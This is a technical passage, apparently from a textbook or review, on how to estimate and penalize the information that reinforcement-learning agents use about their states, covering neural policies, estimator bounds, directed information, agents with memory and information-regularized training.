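Counting state-action pairs doesn't work when the states are images, because a neural network that steers a robot or plays a video game almost never receives exactly the same image twice. If every image occurs once in the record, each has only one recorded action, so the plug-in estimate of H(A|S) is zero and the estimate of I(S;A) equals H(A), whatever the policy is. A network that chose among four moves at random would appear to use 2 bits per decision, although its true I(S;A) is zero.

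Shuffling the actions can't correct this extreme form of the bias in small count tables, because each image still has one action after the shuffle and the estimate stays the same. Subtracting the shuffled estimate from the original would give zero for every policy.

### Reading the probabilities from the network

Neural policies have one great advantage over people. Most networks compute a probability for every action before the program draws one. Anyone with access to the network can read π(a|s) exactly in each state, and then only the marginal action distribution P(a) is unknown. For discrete actions, the procedure is:

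1. Stop training and run the network for many independent episodes, recording the full list of action probabilities in every state it visits.
2. Average these lists over all recorded states to estimate P(a).
3. Compute the divergence of each list from the estimated P(a), and average the divergences. This is the estimate of I(S;A).
4. Draw the same number of episodes at random from the record, with replacement, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form an approximate confidence interval.

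The random network now gets the correct value of zero, because its action probabilities are the same in every state. Step 2 averages these probabilities rather than the sampled actions, which removes one source of chance variation. Step 4 draws whole episodes because neighboring states in an episode are similar. Treating 10,000 consecutive video frames as 10,000 independent observations would make the interval far too narrow.

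The estimate is slightly too low on average. By the golden formula, the average shortfall equals the average divergence of the estimated P(a) from the true one, which is at most about (|A| − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for N independent states. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so it holds even if every image is new. With four actions and 10,000 independent states, the shortfall is at most about 0.0002 bits. If the states within each episode are nearly identical, N is closer to the number of episodes, and 100 episodes could give a shortfall of 0.02 bits.

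The recorded probabilities must be the ones the agent acts on. Many programs usually choose the action they rate highest but, with probability ε, pick any action at random. Suppose there are four actions and four equally frequent states, and a different action is rated highest in each state. The policy information is 2 bits with ε = 0 and 1.50 bits with ε = 0.1. A program that explores during training and stops afterwards therefore has two values of policy information.

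The confidence interval applies to one trained network. Training the same program again from another random starting point can produce a different policy, so a claim about a training method should be based on several networks. Wu and Sims, for example, averaged their results over 50 training runs for each setting.

### Fitting a marginal for continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a set of numbers, such as the force at each joint. The network commonly outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the program draws the action from the resulting Gaussian distribution. The policy π(a|s) is again known exactly, this time as a probability density. But P(a) is now a mixture of one Gaussian per state, which rarely has a simple formula.

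One solution is to fit a convenient distribution q(a) to the agent's actions and use it in place of P(a). The golden formula also holds for densities, so the average of log₂ [π(a|s)/q(a)] exceeds the mutual information by D(P‖q).

Because the error is never negative, the candidate q with the lowest average is the closest to P(a), so we can compare candidates without knowing P(a). We should fit q on some episodes and compute the average on others, because a flexible q can match the actions it was fitted to better than P(a) does, and the average could then fall below I(S;A).

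Suppose a car steers around obstacles. In half of the states the mean steering command is −1 (left), and in the other half it is +1 (right), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The left and right commands practically never overlap, so the policy information is 1 bit. A single Gaussian fitted to all the commands has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. When q is a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, the estimate is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the noise variance:

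½ log₂ (1.01/0.01) ≈ 3.33 bits.

This is more than three times the correct value. The fitted Gaussian is highest near zero, where the car never steers. A q made of two Gaussians would remove nearly all of the error.

Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) use a single Gaussian of this kind in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*. They update its mean and variance during training, and argue that it is guaranteed to approach the true marginal as experience accumulates. The mean and variance do approach the correct values, but the true marginal isn't necessarily Gaussian, so more experience doesn't remove the error in the steering example.

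Treating the parts of an action separately causes a similar error. Suppose two joints always have the same mean command, which varies between states with a standard deviation ten times that of the noise. If the means follow a Gaussian distribution, the true mutual information is 3.83 bits. A q that treats the joints as independent gives 6.66 bits because it counts most of the shared information twice.

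Leibfried and Grau-Moya fit a more flexible marginal. A second network turns random numbers into Gaussian distributions over actions, and q(a) is the average of many such distributions. This average can represent several clusters of actions and the correlations between joints. Since they fit q(a) to the replay buffer, which includes actions from earlier versions of the policy, we should refit it to the finished policy's actions before estimating the mutual information.

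### Batch mixtures

It is also possible to avoid fitting anything. P(a) is the average of π(a|s) over states, so we can approximate it by averaging the policy's own densities over a batch of K sampled states. Poole and colleagues give two versions. For each state sᵢ in the batch, with its action aᵢ, both compute

log₂ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / average of π(aᵢ|sⱼ) over states sⱼ].

Including the state sᵢ in the denominator's average gives a lower bound on I(S;A), because the state that produced an action tends to give that action a high density. Leaving sᵢ out gives an upper bound, because the other states then provide a q(a) that does not depend on sᵢ. Both bounds hold on average over many batches of independently drawn states, so each batch should combine states from many episodes.

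In the steering example, batches of 64 states give an average lower bound of 0.989 bits and an average upper bound of 1.012 bits. The same method works for discrete actions. The four-step procedure above already computes the lower bound with all the recorded states as one batch, so its result is slightly low.

With K sampled states, the lower bound cannot exceed log₂ K, because the average in the denominator is at least 1/K of the state's own density and the ratio is therefore at most K. With 64 states, the limit is 6 bits. When a robot has many joints and little noise, each action may be practically impossible in every other sampled state. The lower bound then stays at log₂ K while the upper bound becomes very large. Poole and colleagues also found large errors in the upper bound when the batch was too small, so a wide gap between the bounds is a sign that more states are needed. Larger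 batches are practical because the network processes each state only once, and 10,000 states raise the limit to 13.3 bits.

### Deterministic policies and exploration noise

Some programs for continuous control output a single action with no noise. If the action varies smoothly with the state, the policy information I(S;A) is infinite. Suppose we divide the range of actions into bins and record only the bin. Merging actions can't raise mutual information, so I(S;A) is at least the mutual information between the state and the bin. Because the policy is deterministic, that equals the entropy of the bin. Halving the bin width raises this entropy by about 1 bit, and we can keep halving the width indefinitely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives the general result that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the supremum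 of the values obtained by dividing them into bins.

A policy that always outputs the same action has zero policy information, and one that outputs only a few different actions has a finite amount. For other deterministic policies, an estimate in bits reflects the width of the bins or the limits of the estimator.

Adding noise makes the value finite, but the value then depends largely on the amount of noise. The table compares the car that steers either left or right with a car whose mean command follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the estimate from a single fitted Gaussian, which is the same for both cars because their commands have the same mean and variance.

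| Standard deviation of the noise | Left-or-right car | Smoothly steering car | Single-Gaussian estimate for either car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 9.97 | 9.97 |

Reducing the noise by a factor of ten adds about 3.3 bits to the smoothly steering car's policy information, although its mean command in every state stays the same. The same reduction would add about 20 bits for an agent with six independent joints. Many training programs adjust the noise automatically, so a change in policy information during training may reflect a change in the noise rather than in how the agent responds to its surroundings.

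To compare two agents fairly, we can add the same level of noise to their mean actions and report that level. The precision of the motors is a natural choice, since finer differences between commands have no physical effect. Many programs also squeeze the Gaussian action into an allowed range. If this step is reversible, it doesn't affect mutual information, and the calculation is easier on the action before squeezing. Cutting off values outside the range can lower the mutual information because it is not reversible.

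### Running averages of the marginal

A running average of recent actions, like the one Wu and Sims use for P(a), makes the estimate of policy information too high when the average lags behind the policy. How long the error lasts depends on λ, the fraction by which the average moves toward each new action. Suppose an agent used four actions equally often and then switched to always taking action 1. Its policy information is now zero. With λ = 0.01, the running average gives action 1 a probability of only 0.73 after 100 steps, so the estimate is 0.46 bits per decision. After 500 steps, the estimate is below 0.01 bits.

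A running average that adapts too quickly can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose an agent goes left for 1,000 steps in one part of a building, then right for 1,000 steps in another, and keeps alternating. With location as the state, its policy information is 1 bit. With λ = 0.1, the average catches up within a few dozen steps of each change, and the estimate is only about 0.02 bits per decision. A wrong marginal is guaranteed to give too high a value only if the same marginal is used in every state. Here the marginal differs between the two parts of the building, so it contains information about the state.

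Neither error matters much if the aim is only to discourage complicated policies during training. To report a value, it is better to stop training, record a set of episodes, and compute P(a) from all of them before calculating the mutual information.

### When only behavior is available

Sometimes the network is not accessible, and researchers have only a record of states and actions. If there are few possible actions, the simplest approach is to train a second network to imitate the agent by predicting its action from the state. Let L be the imitator's average value of −log₂ q(a|s) on episodes it was not trained on, where q(a|s) is the probability it gave to the action the agent took. Then

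I(S;A) ≥ H(A) − L.

This follows from an older bound that Poole and colleagues review, noting that it is usually impractical because the entropy is unknown. The entropy of a few discrete actions, however, is easy to estimate by counting. Suppose an agent picks the right one of four actions 70 percent of the time, as in the image task. A perfect imitator has an L of 1.357 bits, which gives the true value of 0.643 bits. An imitator that gives the right action a probability of 60 percent has an L of 1.388 bits, so the bound falls to 0.612 bits.

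For continuous actions, researchers often train a network called a critic, which gives each state-action pair a score T(s,a). Its task is to give high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to mismatched pairs. A widely used lower bound, in nats, is

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

The second average is hard to estimate because a few very rare pairs with high scores can account for most of it. McAllester and Stratos point out that an event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in N samples. If the samples miss the rare pairs, the estimate of mutual information is too high. Poole and colleagues show that the estimates from MINE, a method of this type, are neither upper nor lower bounds on the mutual information.

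InfoNCE, a contrastive method, is more stable. It takes a batch of K state-action pairs and measures how well the critic can match each state with its own action among the K actions. Picking one item out of K can reveal at most log₂ K bits, so the estimate has the same limit as the batch-mixture lower bound, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Poole and colleagues raise the limit by blending InfoNCE with a less stable method, but this also increases the variance. None of the methods they tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was high and the batch was small.

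McAllester and Stratos prove that this difficulty extends beyond critics. Their result covers any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and, for every possible distribution, gives a valid bound at least 99 percent of the time. When N is at least 50, the bound will not exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96 percent of the time, however large the true value is. With 10,000 samples, this limit is about 34 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

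The proof uses the fact that rare outcomes seldom repeat in a sample. If nearly every outcome in a sample of size N occurs only once, the underlying distribution could have vastly many possible outcomes or only about 100N². A method that is valid for every distribution has to allow for the smaller number, and the logarithm of that number limits the entropy, and therefore the mutual information, that the method can establish.

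These limits have little effect on many agents. In a game with 18 possible moves, for example, policy complexity can't exceed 4.2 bits per decision. The limits matter for agents with very large sets of actions, such as robots with many precisely controlled joints. They also apply only to guaranteed lower bounds. If the policy is known, the average of log₂ [π(a|s)/q(a)] is an upper bound that we can estimate by ordinary sampling. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as long as the log ratio stays within a moderate range.

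The difference is especially important when trying to show that a policy uses little information. A low estimate from a critic or an imitator is weak evidence, because the network may have missed a dependence between states and actions. Only an upper bound can show that the mutual information is low, and the reliable upper bounds described here require access to π(a|s).

### Choosing an estimator for behavior alone

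McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and accepting an estimate that can be too high or too low. Their method fits one model to the actions alone and another to the actions given the states, and subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. In a test with 128-dimensional Gaussian data and a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while InfoNCE gave 4.85, the highest value it could reach. But the data suited the simple models they fitted, and they tuned every method using the true value, which is unknown in practice.

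In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) offer a way to detect unreliable estimates. A critic trained for too long memorizes its data, so they stop training where the estimate on test data is highest and report the estimate on the training data at that point. They then split the data into two parts, three parts and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the average estimate follows a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extend the line to estimate the value for unlimited data. Otherwise, they report that the estimation failed.

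Their results are encouraging for agents that respond to a few features of a complicated image. When 500-dimensional variables were related through only 10 hidden dimensions, 256 samples were enough to recover the true mutual information of 4 bits. When they were related through 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, even about 100,000 samples were not enough. They did not test policies, but an agent that reacts only to the positions of a few objects has a similarly simple relationship between images and actions.

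*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, by Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), compares three families of estimators and finds that none is best in every case. Nearest-neighbor methods, which use the distances between data points, need less computation than critics and were more accurate when the variables had few dimensions, but they were impractical for raw images. Critics worked well with small samples when the mutual information was low, but could not estimate high values. Methods based on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, could estimate high values, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

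One of their test distributions resembles a deterministic policy with discrete actions because a continuous input determines exactly which of several outputs occurs. Both nearest-neighbor methods had their largest average errors on this test. The imitator is therefore a safer choice for an agent with a few discrete actions.

### Checks on policies with a known value

Before trusting any of these estimators, we should test it on artificial policies whose policy information we can calculate. The most realistic test keeps the states that the real agent visited but replaces its actions. For example, we can sort the recorded states into four equal groups by the agent's horizontal position in the simulator and assign a different action to each group. If the position is visible in the image, the policy information is exactly 2 bits, but the estimator still has to work from complicated images that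 never repeat.

| Artificial policy | Correct value in bits | Error that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Same action probabilities in every state | 0 | A critic that memorizes its data, or an outdated marginal |
| A different action for each of four equal groups | 2 | A critic or imitator that misses a real dependence |
| The same, but right only 70 percent of the time | 0.643 | Confusing randomness in the actions with information |
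| Steering left or right with little noise | 1 | A marginal with too simple a shape |
| Gaussian mean commands with standard deviation τ, and noise σ | ½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²) | A batch that is too small, if σ is small |

The test should use the same number of episodes as the real measurement, since an estimator that works with a million states may fail with a thousand. It should also include mutual information values near the one measured for the real agent.

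Shuffling the real data is a useful check on critics and fitted models, though it doesn't help with simple counts here. If each state is paired with an action from a different episode, the true mutual information is close to zero. When McAllester and Stratos did this with pairs of translated sentences, their estimate fell from 54.7 bits to −2.6. Since mutual information can't be negative, the estimator was wrong by at least 2.6 bits. An error of that size hardly matters for a value near 55 bits, but it would make the method useless for an agent that chooses among four actions.

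## Measuring agents that remember

The policies measured so far choose each action from the current state alone. People, animals and many programs also act on what they remember, so the mutual information between state and action at a single moment can be far higher or lower than the complexity of their policies.

Suppose a screen alternates between "odd" and "even" at every step and is equally likely to start on either. An agent goes left on odd and right on even. The screen and the action determine each other, so I(S;A) is 1 bit per decision. But after the first step, the agent could ignore the screen and just reverse its previous move.

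Suppose an agent enters a corridor and sees an arrow that points left or right with equal probability. It goes forward four steps to a junction and turns the way the arrow pointed. The junction always looks the same, so the mutual information between what the agent sees there and which way it turns is zero, even though the turn depends entirely on 1 bit that the agent saw four steps earlier.

### Directed information and transfer entropy

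For the agent in the corridor, the remedy is to replace the current state with the whole history Hₜ, which consists of everything the agent has observed up to step t and every action before it. I(Hₜ;Aₜ) is 1 bit at the junction, as it should be. For the alternating agent, however, it is still 1 bit at every step. The chain rule shows why:

I(Hₜ;Aₜ) = I(A₁…Aₜ₋₁; Aₜ) + I(S₁…Sₜ; Aₜ | A₁…Aₜ₋₁).

The first term measures how well the agent's earlier actions predict its next one, and the second measures how much the states add to that prediction. From the second step on, the first term accounts for the alternating agent's entire bit.

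Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, is the second term added up over all the steps of a run. Transfer entropy is a version that looks back only a limited distance. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, define the transfer entropy of degree (m, n) as the sum over steps of

I(Sₜ₋ₘ…Sₜ; Aₜ | Aₜ₋ₙ…Aₜ₋₁).

The measure of degree (m, n) includes the current state and the m states before it, and conditions on the last n actions. Degree (0, 0) is policy information, calculated at each step and added up. With no limit on m and n, the measure is directed information. The table gives totals in bits for a run of five steps.

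| Measure | Alternating agent | Agent in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy information, or degree (0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Information from the whole history | 5 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy of degree (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Transfer entropy of degree (4, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Directed information | 1 | 1 |

Only directed information gives 1 bit for both agents. Transfer entropy would also do so with degree (4, 1), but a researcher who doesn't know how far back an agent looks may choose too small an m and miss the influence of states on actions.

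When actions are partly random, predicting the next one can require many earlier actions. If the alternating agent goes the wrong way 10 percent of the time, its policy information is 0.53 bits per decision. Conditioning on the previous action lowers this to 0.21 bits, and conditioning on the previous two lowers it to 0.12. Tanaka and colleagues prove that if a policy uses only the current state and the last n actions, conditioning on still earlier actions cannot raise the value.

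Directed information counts only the influence of states on actions. Suppose an agent starts in a fixed place and tosses a coin at each of five steps to decide whether to move left or right. Its positions reveal its first four moves, so the mutual information between the full sequence of positions and the full sequence of actions is 4 bits. The directed information from positions to actions is zero, because the agent's choices don't depend on where it is.

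Tanaka and colleagues also show that when a sensor sends messages to a distant controller and both keep a complete record of the past, the total number of bits sent can't be less than the directed information. If the sensor and the controller remember only a few steps, transfer entropy of the matching degree sets a higher minimum. For the alternating agent, the link must carry at least 1 bit in total if the controller remembers its last move, but 1 bit per step if it remembers nothing. When they wrote, it wasn't known whether a code can always come close to these minimums, although in linear systems with Gaussian noise the gap is at most a small constant.

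These measures don't reveal what happens inside the agent. A program that reads the screen at every step and one that alternates from memory have the same directed information as long as the screen keeps alternating. To tell them apart, someone would have to intervene, for example by freezing the screen on "odd."

### How far back the information comes from

Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, split the information behind an action according to its age. They start with the current observation and then add earlier steps one at a time:

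M₀ = I(Sₜ; Aₜ), M₁ = I(Zₜ₋₁; Aₜ | Sₜ), M₂ = I(Zₜ₋₂; Aₜ | Sₜ, Zₜ₋₁), and so on,

where Z stands for the observation, action and reward of an earlier step. By the chain rule, the terms add up to the information between the action and the whole history.

The only nonzero term is M₄ for the agent in the corridor, which is 1 bit at the junction, and M₀ for the alternating agent, which is also 1 bit. By this measure, then, the alternating agent uses no memory. Its screen and its previous action both predict its next move. Dann and colleagues attribute the shared information to the screen because they consider the current observation first, whereas directed information attributes it to the earlier actions.

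They tried the method on 49 agents, each trained for 50 million steps on a different Atari video game. The agents were deep Q-networks, which learn to predict from the screen's pixels how much reward each action will bring. Each network receives the last four frames of the game, so its memory is known exactly, but not how much of it the agent uses. In a ball game, for example, one frame shows where the ball is, but the agent needs an earlier frame to tell which way it is moving.

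The researchers recorded 10,000 games by each agent and estimated M₀ to M₃ by counting, with a correction for small samples. To test whether a term could be due to chance, they replaced each action with one drawn at random from the agent's overall action frequencies and recalculated the term. They did this 100 times and called a term significant if it reached the 95th percentile of the recalculated values. The agents' use of earlier frames differed sharply from game to game.

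This test is not quite right for the memory terms M₁ to M₃. It should measure whether earlier frames add information about the action once the current frame is known, but replacing actions at random removes their dependence on the current frame as well as on earlier ones. A stricter test would swap actions only between moments with the same current frame, which is possible only if frames recur. The estimates are also limited by how often frames recur, since a frame that appears only once has no second case to compare it with and contributes practically nothing to the memory terms. The method may therefore underestimate memory use in games whose screens rarely repeat.

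Dann and colleagues also prove that the memory terms give a lower bound on the size of the agent's memory. Let K be the smallest number of memory configurations that could reproduce the policy. The memory and the current observation together determine the action probabilities, so the rest of the history has nothing to add. Whatever the past reveals about the action, the memory must therefore reveal too. It can't reveal more than its own entropy, which is at most log₂ K bits. Hence

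M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₜ₋₁ ≤ log₂ K.

For the agent in the corridor, both sides of the bound are 1 bit, because two configurations are enough, one for each direction of the arrow. The bound can be far too low for an agent that uses its memory a little at a time. Suppose an agent sees a random ten-digit code and later enters it one digit per step. Each action uses log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits from the past, but when the agent starts entering the code, its memory must hold all ten digits, or about 33 bits.

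Averaging over a whole run can hide memory use, just as it hides responses to rare states. The theorem still holds if we look only at moments when the agent is likely to need its memory, provided we select them using the history and the current observation.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent stores its memories. It covers recurrent networks, which update an internal summary at every step, and transformers, which look back over a stored sequence of observations. Long histories almost never repeat, so counting is impractical here too, but we can again read the action probabilities π(aₜ|hₜ) from the network, where hₜ is the history, and train a second model q to predict the action from earlier actions alone. By the golden formula, the average of

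log₂ [π(aₜ|hₜ) / q(aₜ|a₁…aₜ₋₁)],

added up over the steps of an episode, is an upper bound on the directed information.

### Penalizing information over a whole task

An agent that is penalized for using information throughout a task can plan ahead to need less of it. Tanaka and colleagues look for the policy that minimizes the expected loss on a task plus β times the transfer entropy. Because β multiplies the information term here, it is the inverse of the trade-off parameter used elsewhere. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state and the last n actions.

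Finding that policy can be difficult because the problem is generally not convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best. In one example, the state starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a penalty of 1 unit if its choice differs from the state. Its choice then becomes the next state, and it chooses again under the same rule. The agent also receives a penalty of 1 unit per nat of information.

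An agent that always chooses 0 is wrong half the time at the first step, but the next state is certain to be 0, so it makes no second mistake. It uses no information, and its total expected cost is 0.5. Always choosing 1 has the same cost, and any small change to either policy raises it. A policy that treats the two states symmetrically has a cost of at least 0.76. Tanaka and colleagues extend the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to such problems by alternating a forward pass, which updates the state frequencies, with a backward pass, which updates the policy. If the algorithm starts from a perfectly symmetric policy, the policy stays symmetric and its cost ends at 0.76.

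The degree of transfer entropy can also change which behavior is best. In a simulated maze, a short route passed several dead ends, and a longer one was simpler. With a penalty of degree (0, 0), the computed policy usually took the longer route when the penalty had a high weight, and the short one when the weight was ten times lower. With a penalty of degree (0, 1), it took the short route even at the higher weight, probably because repeating the same move along a straight passage adds little to a penalty that conditions on the previous action.

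He, Charalambous and Stavrou (2025), in *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints*, reverse the roles of cost and information. They minimize directed information while keeping the expected cost of every step below a limit. In the example with two choices, limiting errors to 30 percent per step would rule out both always choosing 0 and always choosing 1, since each policy is wrong half the time at the first step.

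This makes the problem convex at each step, but only for a given belief, meaning the probabilities that someone who saw only the actions would assign to the previous state. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the method has to approximate. He and colleagues prepare a policy for a coarse grid of beliefs, looking only 5 steps ahead, and then improve it during a run of 100 steps. In a test with two states and two actions, this gave a lower cost than their earlier method on the same grid. The test doesn't show how well the method would handle larger problems, which would need many more grid points.

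Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, assume that the agent remembers the previous state and action at no cost. They count only what the new state adds, I(S′;A′|s,a), where S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The total over a run is a form of causally conditioned directed information, meaning that each step is conditioned on the past but never on the future. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

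J(s,a) = I(S′;A′|s,a) + average of J(S′,A′).

The information the agent will use after taking action a in state s is the amount it uses at the next step plus the average amount it uses later. Future reward adds up the same way, so Tiomkin and Tishby combine the two in one equation, where β multiplies the reward.

After the first step, this measure is zero for the alternating agent, because the previous screen predicts the next move. It is also zero for the agent in the corridor if we define the state to include the arrow's direction, because the previous state contains that direction. More generally, the measure is zero whenever the previous state and action determine the next state, however much the agent's behavior varies from place to place.

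Tiomkin and Tishby tested their equation in a maze with 625 cells. When information was penalized heavily relative to reward, the agent took a long route that avoided a narrow door. When the penalty was smaller, the agent used the door, and the information was highest at the entrance. However, their solution assumes that all next actions are equally likely given the previous state and action. The correct prediction of the next action is the policy's average over the possible next states. By the golden formula, any other prediction can only raise the result, so the values in their maps may be too high.

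### Treating memory as part of the world

A limited memory can be as much of a constraint as a limited sensor. Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, include both by treating the agent's memory as part of the outside world. Reading the memory is then like using another sensor, and writing to it is like taking another action. If Y is the content of the memory before a step and Y′ is its content afterwards, the agent becomes a memoryless policy that turns the pair (Y, S) into the pair (A, Y′). Its policy information is

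I(Y,S; A,Y′).

Fox and Tishby work out the solution for linear systems with Gaussian noise. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) gives the same reduction for any task in which the agent sees only part of the state.

By this measure, remembering uses information at every step. The agent in the corridor stores the arrow's direction at the first step, keeps it for three more and acts on it at the fifth. Each step uses 1 bit, so the total is 5 bits, compared with 1 bit of directed information. The alternating agent also uses 5 bits, whether it reads the screen or remembers its last move.

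Calculating this value requires access to the agent's memory, because agents that behave identically can store different information. An agent that saved every screen it saw but never used them would have a high value. The value can be infinite for a recurrent network whose memory holds continuous numbers without noise, as it can for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

Fox explains why the best policy for such an agent is hard to find. The agent can't use information it doesn't take in, and it has no reason to take in information it doesn't use, so it can get stuck ignoring something valuable. The best policy may also be periodic, following different rules at different steps in a repeating cycle. The agent then needs a clock, and reading the clock may use information too.

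### Action chunks

People often perform familiar actions in fixed sequences, or chunks, such as the keystrokes of a common word. Lai explains this with conditional policy compression, in which a policy's complexity depends only on the information the state adds to what the person already knows, such as the previous action.

Suppose that, in the image task, image 2 always follows image 1, image 4 always follows image 3, and the two pairs come up equally often in random order. A participant who always presses the best key has a policy information of 2 bits per decision. If we condition on her previous key press, she needs 1 bit for the first image of each pair and none for the second, an average of 0.5 bits. She still earns as much. The savings come from the predictable order of the images, so her previous key press would not help if the order were completely random. In Lai's experiments, people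 did use chunks to take advantage of predictable order.

Lai also suggests how the brain might do this, based on studies of brain lesions and learned movement sequences. The dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, would learn a default policy that follows from recent history, while the dorsomedial striatum, another part, would provide more flexible but more demanding control. In *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding*, Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues propose that compressing sensory information could explain both action chunks and how activity in the dorsolateral striatum tracks time. Chunking and timing are plausibly connected, since someone who acts without looking needs another way to know when to make the next move.

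### Paying only for what the agent fails to predict

An agent with a model of its surroundings can predict more than its previous actions reveal. Eysenbach and colleagues use this in robust predictable control, a training method with three parts. An encoder turns each state into an internal representation z, a policy chooses an action based on z, and a model predicts the next representation, z′, from z and the action. When the next state s′ arrives, the agent pays

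log φ(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z,a),

where φ is the encoder's probability for z′ and m is the model's. On average, this is the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the model's prediction, so it is zero if the prediction was exactly right. All three parts are trained to maximize reward minus this cost. The agent therefore learns to predict better and also to prefer situations that it can predict.

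An alternating agent with a good model would add no policy complexity after the first step. The encoder uses only the current state, so the agent in the corridor would lose track of the arrow's direction unless the state still included it.

Prediction helped a lot when information was scarce. At 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot scored 3,562 points with robust predictable control, 1,978 with a recurrent network that had an information penalty, and about 530 with methods that compressed each observation separately.

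The researchers also tested two simulated robots with some observations missing, letting the model fill the gaps. With no observations missing, all the methods did about equally well, but robust predictable control kept more of its reward as the gaps became more frequent. In other tests, agents trained to use less information coped better with heavier bodies and more slippery ground. The researchers acknowledge that using fewer bits often lowers reward on the original task.

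They also prove a guarantee for an agent that receives no observations after the start and relies entirely on its model. Its expected return is at most R√(C/2) lower than with observations, where R is the highest possible return and C is the information cost per episode in nats. With C = 0.02, the loss is at most 10 percent of R. Once C reaches 2 nats, the bound equals R and guarantees nothing. At 0.3 bits per observation, C reaches 2 nats after about ten observations, so only the experiments provide evidence that the walking robot is robust.

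The measured complexity depends on the quality of the model as well as on the agent's behavior, so a high value may mean only that the model predicts badly.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what we assume the agent already has, since information it already has costs nothing.

| Question | Measure | Costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| How closely do actions follow the current state? | Policy information | Nothing |
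| How much must a sensor send to a controller that remembers its actions? | Directed information, or transfer entropy if memory is short | Earlier actions |
| How much memory does the behavior require, at minimum? | M₁ + M₂ + … | The current observation |
| How much do actions depend on changes that the last step did not predict? | Causally conditioned information | The previous state and action |
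| How much must the sensors and memory carry together? | I(Y,S; A,Y′) | Nothing |
| How much must an agent with its own model observe? | The cost in robust predictable control | Whatever the model predicts |

If only behavior is available, a good start is to calculate policy information, the information that the whole history gives about actions, and the directed information at each step. If the history gives more information about actions than the current state does, the agent is using its memory, and policy information underestimates the policy's complexity. If directed information is well below policy information, the actions follow a pattern that the agent could largely continue without observing the state, and directed information is the better measure of what it still needs to observe. If all three are about equal, policy information is enough.

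## Training agents to use less information about the state

Most reinforcement-learning programs maximize reward and use whatever information about the state that takes. To make an agent use less, researchers subtract an information cost from the reward at every step of training:

adjusted reward = reward − (1/β) ln [π(a|s)/P(a)].

The logarithm is the policy cost of the chosen action in nats, and its average is the policy information. The factor 1/β is the penalty weight, the reward subtracted per nat. Several of the papers below use β or ε for the penalty weight, so their β is the inverse of the trade-off parameter β used here.

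Suppose a program plays the image task with a penalty weight of 0.1, and presses the right key 70 percent of the time and each wrong key 10 percent of the time. The penalty subtracts 0.103 points when the program presses the right key. It adds 0.092 points when the program presses a wrong key, because that press has a negative policy cost. On average the program loses 0.045 points per decision, which is 0.1 times its policy information of 0.446 nats.

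The program has to learn P(a) as well as the policy, so it alternates between updating the two, as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does.

### Why states can't be updated one at a time

In a task with many steps, a program needs to know the value V(s) of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. The standard method is the Bellman update, which sets V(s) to the highest value of

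R(s,a) + γ × average of V(s′)

over all actions a, where R(s,a) is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future and s′ is the next state. Repeating this for every state leads to the correct values.

An information cost with a fixed reference distribution q(a) changes the formula only slightly. The new value is

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ q(a)·exp(β[R(s,a) + γ × average of V(s′)]).

This is called the soft Bellman update, and *Trading Value and Information in MDPs* (Rubin, Shamir and Tishby, 2012) was among the first papers to study it. For large β it approaches the ordinary update, and for small β it gives the value of choosing actions at random from q. The program can still update each state separately, using only the values of the states that might come next.

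When the reference distribution is the agent's own overall action distribution, P(a), the penalty for an action in one state depends on what the agent does in all the others, because P(a) averages the policy over all states. Suppose an agent always goes right at one position in a corridor. If it makes each of four moves equally often overall, the penalty for going right there is 2 bits. If it goes right 97 percent of the time overall, the penalty for the same move is 0.04 bits. The best action at this position may therefore change when the agent learns something about a different part of the corridor.

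The policy also changes how often each state occurs. Like Tishby and Polani, Leibfried and Grau-Moya kept the state frequencies fixed in their 2019 proof to avoid this difficulty. They started with any bounded estimate of V and alternated the updates of π and P(a). After M rounds from a uniform policy, the average value over states is within ln|A|/(βM) of the best that this estimate of V allows. With five actions, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the gap is at most 0.016 reward units.

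The proof covers a single Bellman update. A program has to repeat that update many times, with a new estimate of V each time, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya did not prove that this converges. The usual convergence proof doesn't apply because it relies on updating each state independently. The values did converge in a test on a 16 × 16 grid.

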